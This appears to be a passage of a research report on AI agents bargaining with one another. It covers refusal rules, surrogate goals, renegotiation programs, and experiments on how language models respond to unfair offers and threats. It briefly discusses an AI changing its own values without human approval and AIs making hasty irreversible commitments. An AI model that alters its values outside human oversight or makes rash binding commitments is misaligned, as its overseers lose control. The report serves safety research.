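The dispute therefore depends on what agents believe when they commit. Targets have an advantage if proposers expect most agents to refuse unfair demands. Demanding 6 is worthwhile for A only if A believes that B will accept with a probability above 5/6. A widely known norm of refusal makes this belief less plausible, even if A knows nothing specific about B. The critic who described the symmetry accepted that cooperation among targets might break it in the targets' favour, but thought that other considerations might favour threateners.

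Fair demands also have the advantage of being compatible with more policies. In his 2023 essay, DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to become the norm. He notes that a wider range of agents accept symmetric demands, and that evolution tends to favour agents with a taste for symmetric kinds of fairness. He also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he disagrees with those who think the refusal rule makes this nearly certain.

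His reasons for doubt mostly concern agents that are unusual or hurried. Some may value a large share enough to accept the risk, or may be very confident that others will give way. An AI could also gain enough power to bargain over high stakes before it is good at bargaining. Competitive pressure may lead it to commit before it has communicated with anyone.

A commenter on the 2023 essay suggested that agents would moderate their demands once they learned that a counterpart refuses high ones. DiGiovanni replied that, by the same argument, an aggressive agent can lock in a high demand and expect the others to moderate theirs. He added that if some agents are committed to high demands, an agent that insists on fairness with everyone is also taking a risk.

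### A remedy that leaves the demands alone

Agents that can't be sure of making compatible demands can still try to make clashes less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties would by default go to war over a territory, but they could instead instruct their delegates to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

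Suppose the territory is worth 10 units, the war would cost each side 3, and A would win 60 percent of the time. War gives A an average of 3 units and B an average of 1, while the lottery at the same odds gives them averages of 6 and 4. Each side gains 3 units from the lottery, whatever the odds. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing that 6 to 4 is a fair division, but they must agree on how likely each is to win, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

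Let **p** be the programs the agents would have used. A safe Pareto improvement is a transformation *f* such that, for every **p** in some set *P*, no agent is worse off under *f*(**p**) than under **p**. According to DiGiovanni, the idea first appeared in this general form in a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In their version, principals have delegates play a game for them, but don't know how the delegates will play it and can't even assign probabilities to the ways they might. The principals therefore give the delegates a different game, chosen so that every principal does at least as well as in the original game, however the delegates approach it.

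A fairness norm protects agents by changing what they demand and accept. The main examples of safe Pareto improvements leave demands unchanged and reduce the harm that results when they are incompatible. DiGiovanni considers leaving demands unchanged an advantage, because lower demands would make an agent easier to exploit and higher demands would make conflict more likely.

### Surrogate goals

The earliest of these methods gives threateners something harmless to threaten. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

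*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner tells his AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

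The same method would help Bob against Alice's button. Under the refusal rule, Bob's agent pays just under a third of the time, which leaves him with about $3,000 on average if she threatens him anyway. Suppose the agent also pays just under a third of the time when Alice threatens to burn $500 of her own money, the same amount she would lose by pressing the button. Alice expects just under $10,000 with either threat. But when she threatens to burn her own money, Bob keeps all of his if his agent refuses, so he averages about $9,667.

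The surrogate threat has to be harmless to Bob and cost Alice as much as the original one. Alice must also believe that the agent responds to both threats in the same way. If she does, she has no reason to prefer either. DiGiovanni's version gives her a small incentive to choose the surrogate by making it slightly cheaper for the same effect. For example, Bob's agent could treat a threat to burn $490 like a threat to press the $500 button. A larger discount could compensate Alice for any doubt about whether the agent will treat the two threats alike.

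The discount slightly lowers the highest probability at which the agent can pay without making threats profitable, from 33.3 to 32.9 percent if Alice loses only $490 when the agent refuses. Bob could instead make his agent a little less likely to give in to threats to press the button. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this would change how the agent responds to someone who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence.

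A language-model agent may struggle to treat the two threats alike, because it can recognise that burning the money would not hurt its principal. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore split the task into three steps with separate prompts. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces. Finally, the model is given only the translation and decides whether to give in. In tests on 101 scenarios, the three-step method and fine-tuning both reproduced the responses to ordinary threats much better than a simple instruction did, and the three-step method had the fewest side effects.

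Surrogate goals don't require Bob to predict how often Alice would have threatened him. He would need that estimate to set the right amount if he instead offered her a fixed payment not to threaten him.

### Renegotiation after a clash

In the renegotiation method of DiGiovanni and colleagues, each agent submits a program containing a default program, which makes its demand. The renegotiation program then works as follows:

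1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, it plays its default.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. If both use renegotiation programs, they can keep these demands but agree to fight for control without the device. This is still not a good outcome, but it is better for both than the device being triggered.

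However, the agents may prefer different improvements. After both have demanded 6 of the 10 units, A might propose 5.5 to 4.5 and B the reverse, which repeats the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program list all the outcomes it would accept. If any outcomes are on both lists, a selection rule picks an efficient one from among them.

Suppose the client permits only divisions between 6 to 4 and 4 to 6, so every efficient deal gives each agent at least 4. If both demand 6, each adds to its list every outcome that gives the other exactly 4 and itself at least 4. The only outcome they both add is 4 each, which they can reach by splitting the units evenly with probability 80 percent and otherwise abandoning the job. A has offered B no more than B would have got by accepting A's demand, so B gains nothing by insisting on 6 against an A that does this. A's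 list can still include the outcomes A prefers, in case B accepts one of them.

Each list also has to depend on the other agent's program. If A offered 4 each to everyone, the selection rule might choose this outcome even when B would have agreed to something better for A. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents prefer to renegotiate at least this far under certain assumptions, mainly that each agent is certain the others won't punish it for extending its list this way.

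The theorem guarantees each agent only the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni's summary is that no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. This is correct for two demands of 6 under the client's restriction, where each agent gets at least 4 units instead of 0. But if the client permitted any division, including 10 to 0, the guaranteed minimum would be 0 and the theorem would not help.

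The agents may also need a way to check that everyone has kept the agreement. Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied a version that uses token games, which DiGiovanni includes in his survey of the field. The agents first agree on a table that assigns a real outcome to every combination of announcements. Each agent then makes an announcement, and they carry out the outcome the table assigns. For example, the table could give each agent 4 units if both announce "I insist on 6". Anyone who has seen the table, the announcements and the final actions can tell whether an agent broke its promise, without reading its code.

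### Whether cheaper clashes lead to higher demands

Agents may take more risks if clashes do less damage. Suppose two agents again choose between locking in a demand for 6 units and waiting, but a clash now leaves each with 4 units instead of 0. If each still locks in one time in five, their average rises from 4.8 to 4.96 units. However, locking in is no longer risky. If the other agent waits, an agent gets 6 units by locking in and 5 by waiting. If the other locks in, it gets 4 whether it locks in or waits. If both respond to this incentive, they lock in every time and get only 4 units each. This is less than the 4.8 they averaged without the remedy, even though the remedy's only direct effect is to make clashes less harmful.

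DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take greater risks. He expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if their participation doesn't encourage others to demand more, and he proposes two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same as it would have if the other agent had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that the other agent would not take part.

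The agents that always lock in satisfy participation independence, because they choose their programs without seeing each other's. But they violate the stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, because they would have locked in only one time in five without the prospect of a fallback. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether agents should insist on foreknowledge independence.

A shared fairness norm can change the outcome. Suppose some agents hold out for exactly 5 instead of waiting or locking in 6. The table shows each row agent's payoff, first without the fallback of 4 units each and then with it.

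| | Other waits | Other holds out for 5 | Other locks in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waits** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Holds out for 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Locks in 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

Locking in 6 is better than holding out only if the agents that wait outnumber those that hold out, by more than five to one without the fallback and by any margin with it. The fallback therefore makes aggression more attractive in a population where few agents insist on fairness.

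But the fallback also means that an agent loses nothing by insisting on fairness. An agent that holds out against a demand for 6 would otherwise give up 4 units, but with the fallback it gets 4 units whether it holds out or gives way. It therefore no longer gains by leaving others to enforce the norm. If most agents hold out, an agent that locks in a demand for 6 usually gets 4 units instead of 5. This depends on the client's restriction, which makes the fallback equal to what an agent would get by giving way.

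The refusal rule gives a similar result. If A gets 4 units after a refusal, B can accept a demand for 6 with probability at most (5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or one half, instead of 5/6. But B gets 4 units whether it accepts or refuses, so it might as well refuse every time.

DiGiovanni acknowledges in his agenda that the algorithm in the 2024 paper offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates, however aggressively, so counterparts risk little by making their lists more demanding. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni says he still has to confirm it formally.

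Agents might also judge each other by crude signs. For example, an agent that refuses to renegotiate might demand more from every agent that is willing to, without checking what each one offers. The theorem's assumption that agents won't punish willingness to renegotiate would then be false.

### Why compare only with the default?

DiGiovanni's agenda restates a gap that Oesterheld pointed out in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. Suppose Bob can prove that giving his agent a surrogate goal is better for everyone than deploying it with its original goals, however the agents bargain. This doesn't establish that the surrogate goal is better than the other instructions Bob could give, such as telling his agent to ignore all threats or to demand more for itself.

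DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid this gap by starting from any program the agents might choose, including one that ignores threats or makes a higher demand. If Bob prefers such a program, he can make it the default inside a renegotiation program, so he no longer has to choose between it and the improvement. But he still has to believe that adding renegotiation won't cause others to treat him worse, so this approach depends more on the assumption about punishment.

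Vojta Kovarik published another critique of surrogate goals in 2021. His main objection was that the usual framing unrealistically treats using a surrogate goal as a single decision, with everything else held fixed. Oesterheld notes that if people expect their AI to have a surrogate goal in twenty years, they might make many earlier decisions differently, including how to train it. The comparison with what would have happened without the surrogate goal then becomes less clear.

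### Adopting it in time

The order of decisions matters for the same reason. If Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal first and the agent then sets the demands, it cares about the surrogate threats it may provoke and so has a reason not to provoke too many. If Bob sets the demands himself, knowing that any threats will target the surrogate goal, he has little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

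Adopting surrogate goals first may also make it easier to prove that an agent would have made the same demand without them. DiGiovanni suggests that if a principal gives its agent a surrogate goal and then leaves all decisions to the agent, others might only need to verify the change of goal. He presents this as a question for research.

Developers could accidentally make the remedy impossible. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. An AI could also rule out the remedy itself by hastily committing to a crude demand that leaves no room for renegotiation.

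A commenter on the agenda asked why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that AIs, or the people overseeing them, may make irreversible commitments before thinking carefully about bargaining. He plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments.

### The division stays as unfair as before

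These methods don't make the division fairer, even if agents adopt them in time. In the lottery over the territory, the country with the stronger army still wins more often. A surrogate goal leaves Alice with the same chance of getting Bob's $1,000. If Bob's agent gave in to every threat, Alice would never have to carry one out, and the surrogate goal would save him nothing.

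## How language-model agents respond to unfair offers and threats

Whether an agent gets a fair share depends on which deals it refuses. Its refusals protect it if it is more likely to refuse less fair offers and proposers expect this. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether language-model agents behave this way, although researchers mostly ran them to answer other questions.

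### Which offers the models refuse

When two copies of a model play the ultimatum game, the responder may never see a low offer. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) therefore fixed the offers in advance. Twelve open-weight models responded to nine offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with at least twenty games per offer. In a second version of the game, the responder got 40 points for refusing.

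The models differed widely in which offers they accepted. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 refused almost every offer in the ordinary game, although the offers went up to an even split. Between these extremes, the thresholds were 25 points for Qwen3-14B, 33 for two Qwen2.5 models, and 50 for Mistral.

In the second version, an agent maximizing its points should have refused every offer below 40. R1-Distill, the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, refused offers of up to 37 points over 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models raised their thresholds, but Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10 even though refusing had become more attractive.

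Even R1-Distill would be exploitable, however. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, the surplus in the second version is 60 points, and an equal split of it gives the responder 70. By accepting 40, R1-Distill leaves the whole surplus to the proposer. If it followed the refusal rule, it would accept even an offer of 50 only with a probability just under 30/50, or 60 percent.

Some refusals may also be copies of human behaviour. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game but had one in the second version, where it refused 30 points and accepted 33 and 37. People often refuse offers below about a third of the sum, and Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B's threshold the clearest case of a memorised boundary. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises the same possibility. Most models in that study refused unfair offers more often after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people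 do, but descriptions of this effect are probably common in the models' training data. A model that has learned how people play the ultimatum game may not refuse an equally unfair deal that looks different.

Refusals can also fade with repetition. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes 300 pairs of simulated people who played ten rounds. Responders refused low offers much more often than high ones, but proposers still lowered their average offer from 40.0 to 26.9. The refusal rate rose to 19 percent in the seventh round and then fell to about 2 percent. If the sum was 100, a proposer offering 26.9 would keep 73.1. The refusal rule would have responders accept such an offer at most 68 percent of the time. They accepted about 98 percent of the time, so the proposer could expect about 72, compared with 50 from an even split.

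In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, language models accepted most offers, while programs that calculated the best trade from probabilities often refused. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models play an ultimatum game over 100 units, always against a different model. In the English-language games, responders accepted 93.1 percent of the time, and proposers averaged 62 units while responders averaged 36.

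| Study | Agents | Game | Offers to the responder | Refusals | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf | 12 open-weight models | Ultimatum game, at least 20 games per offer | 10 to 50 of 100, fixed in advance | From none to nearly all, depending on the model | Same as refusals in the ordinary game |
| *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* | 300 pairs of simulated people | Ultimatum game, 10 rounds | 40.0 on average, falling to 26.9 | Up to 19%, then about 2% | Same as refusals |
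| Sinha and colleagues | 4 models in 12 pairings | Ultimatum game, 360 games in English | 43.3 of 100 on average at first | 6.9% | Unclear |
| Liang and Xu | 9 models, each against a copy of itself | Supply contract, 2,160 negotiations | Set by the agents over up to 10 rounds | 1.1% ended without a deal | 4.6%, not counting delay |

The loss in the third row is unclear because the two average payoffs add up to about 98 units, which is too high for the acceptance rate if both agents got nothing after every refusal.

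Among Liang and Xu's weakest models, two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of the money-losing contracts. Although the prompts told agents to reject such contracts, 36.2 percent of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20 percent of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B ended in one. The rate was at most 2.9 percent among the seven reasoning models. More capable models therefore largely avoid losses, but an agent that avoids every loss can still accept an unfair offer, such as one unit out of ten.

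Refusing an offer in these experiments usually has no real consequences, so a model's refusals may not predict how it would handle a customer's money. Two research environments are closer to ordinary commerce. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate the prices of real consumer products, and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where agents find, message and pay each other. Researchers could use them to check whether a model that refuses an offer of 20 points out of 100 also rejects an equally lopsided sale.

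### Proposers that do not foresee a refusal

A reliable refusal may still fail to deter a bad offer. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), the model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups that could adopt a plan only if all three representatives voted for it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without an agreement. The second representative asked for a plan paying 51, 58 and 60. The first representative chose the only plan that went to a vote, and it proposed one paying 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so the proposer's group got 41 points. Another available plan would have paid 57, 47 and 50, which was better for the proposer's group than the requested plan and better for everyone than no agreement.

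Ali ran 60 such games, each with two versions of the proposer. Across both versions, 83 offers would have cost one group points, and that group's representative refused every time. All 37 offers that would benefit everyone passed. The representatives had an easy task, because each saw its payoff from the offer next to its payoff from no agreement, and the offers they refused would have paid them less.

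The proposers did much worse. In the standard version, only 6 of their 60 offers would have benefited everyone, whereas choosing plans at random would have produced about 30 such offers. When the proposers also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Even then, they may have picked a plan marked "3" without thinking about the vote.

The argument for a shared norm depends on proposers adapting to the responses they expect. Here, the same model played every role, so a proposer could in principle have predicted the votes from how it would vote itself. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in agents that accurately modelled what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Responders that follow a fairness norm may therefore have to refuse more often than the theory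 predicts, because proposers keep making demands that fail. This gives responders a reason to state their policy before the offer.

A refusal must also be able to block the deal if it is to protect an agent. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared majority rule with unanimity in twelve games where the groups' interests conflicted, each played under two message conditions. Under majority rule, a plan passed in 15 of 24 cases, always at one group's expense. Only two plans passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Requiring unanimity protected the groups from losses, but they missed most of the possible gains.

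### Whether different models fail more often

The small learning agents in the 2021 experiments often failed when they held different standards of fairness. Pairs of different language models have not shown this weakness in negotiations. Liang and Xu paired the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with one another in 1,440 negotiations, and every one ended in a deal, as did all negotiations between copies of the same model. The mixed pairs achieved 95.1 to 98.7 percent of the possible surplus before subtracting the cost of delay.

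The models always reached a deal, but they differed in how much of the surplus they got. Against models from other companies, Gemini-3-Pro got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. The perfect agreement rate may therefore only mean that the softer agent gave way.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, the advantage of pairing different models over pairing two copies of the same model shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible. GPT-5 Mini paired with Qwen 3.5 did better than two copies of GPT-5 Mini when goals conflicted strongly, but worse when goals were more compatible.

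*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports that knowing their partner was a copy helped models when both had to choose the same action, but hurt them when they had to choose different ones. Identical agents have no obvious way to decide which of them should take which role. In Chicken, for example, two copies that reason their way to the same action either both yield or both crash.

### What shifts the split

If a responder follows the refusal rule, the other side cannot get better terms by being more persistent or by opening with a higher demand. Current models are much easier to influence. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67 percent of the surplus when the prompts made it the more patient side and about 26 percent when they made it the less patient one. Patience should affect the split in theory, but across all nine models it had less effect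 than predicted. Buyers got 40 percent where the theoretical benchmark was 13 percent, and 71 percent where it was 91 percent. This pull towards an even split could come from a sense of fairness, but it could also come from the models failing to work out how much patience is worth.

The split also shifts in favour of the stronger model. A GPT-5-mini buyer got only 35 percent against a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52 percent against a GPT-5-mini seller. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage came from holding out longer.

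Cosentino and colleagues found that final deals depended heavily on the opening offers and less on how much each side valued the items. Gemini-3-Pro, the most successful model in Liang and Xu's mixed pairs, opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. If a high opening demand improves the final terms, proposers have an incentive to make one.

An agent's instructions can also change the outcome of a negotiation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people took part, their agents conducted 182,812 negotiations, and the results suggest that prompt strategy was a central influence on the outcomes.

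Agents' behaviour also depends on factors unrelated to the terms of the deal. When Sinha and colleagues had their agents bargain in Punjabi instead of English, the average first offer fell from 43.3 to 38.0 units. In Gujarati, offers stayed about the same but the acceptance rate fell to 84.4 percent. Bin Tareaf found even larger effects in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Giving the agents a self-interested persona ended all cooperation in two models, and listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

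Fair behaviour may also depend on how similarly the agents value the outcome. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents acted alike when their valuations were almost equal, and one of them passed up actions that would have given it a higher payoff. When the gap between their valuations became large, they suddenly switched to selfish play. A model's behaviour in an even game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in asymmetric bargains, where standards of fairness conflict.

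This sensitivity weakens a norm in two ways. Proposers cannot learn what to expect from a responder whose refusals depend on the language or the order of the options, and they may have to relearn its behaviour after each update, since the cooperation rates Affonso measured changed greatly between versions. A proposer that can run its own copy of the model can also search for wording that makes the responder give in.

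### Threats

None of these experiments tests how a model responds to a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues measured such responses to test surrogate goals. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him unless he buys an entry in its business directory. The researchers sampled each model's answer to each scenario twenty times to estimate how often the model would give in.

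Preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues revealed two opposite problems. Some models seemed never to give in, but even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends its campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that models rarely see such threats in their training text. When somebody in a story threatens to bake very salty bread, the other person usually has a reason to mind.

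An agent that gives in to anything phrased as a threat is easy to exploit, because the threatener can choose a threat that it would lose almost nothing by carrying out. The refusal rule is strictest for these threats. An agent that never gives in is safer, but it is stricter than the rule requires when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat.

The final experiments do not establish how often models give in by default, because the researchers wrote prompts that made the models' responses varied enough to measure and told the models not to give in to pointless threats. They also used old versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results were already out of date when they were published in 2026. The scenarios could still be useful for testing newer models. Each includes what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, so researchers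 could vary that loss and check whether an agent becomes less willing to give in as the loss shrinks.

### Commitments that rule out a remedy

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes testing whether current models make or recommend hasty commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for such a commitment. A model would also fail if it didn't suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one was clearly advisable.

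Other tests concern the model's reasoning. A model might misjudge whether a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement even after reading a definition, or reject one because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. It might be overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. It might also commit itself in a high-stakes decision without using the time and tools it has to look for relevant information. DiGiovanni proposes starting with conversations, then moving to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to more realistic simulations.

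The tests target only clear mistakes, because a model that learned to delay every commitment might also delay one that made a safe Pareto improvement possible. DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow for the tests and gives a rough account of which mistakes count as clear in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*.

This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests of models' willingness to make such commitments and a benchmark still under construction, but gives no failure rates. It also says very limited staff capacity is slowing progress.

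According to the agenda, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks. The Center presents this as anecdotal, and it should carry little weight until the benchmark produces results. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will transfer to future ones.

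The Center also wants to find out whether explanatory material in a model's prompt corrects the mistakes. If it does, developers would have a simple remedy and, according to the agenda, could also add such material to the training data.
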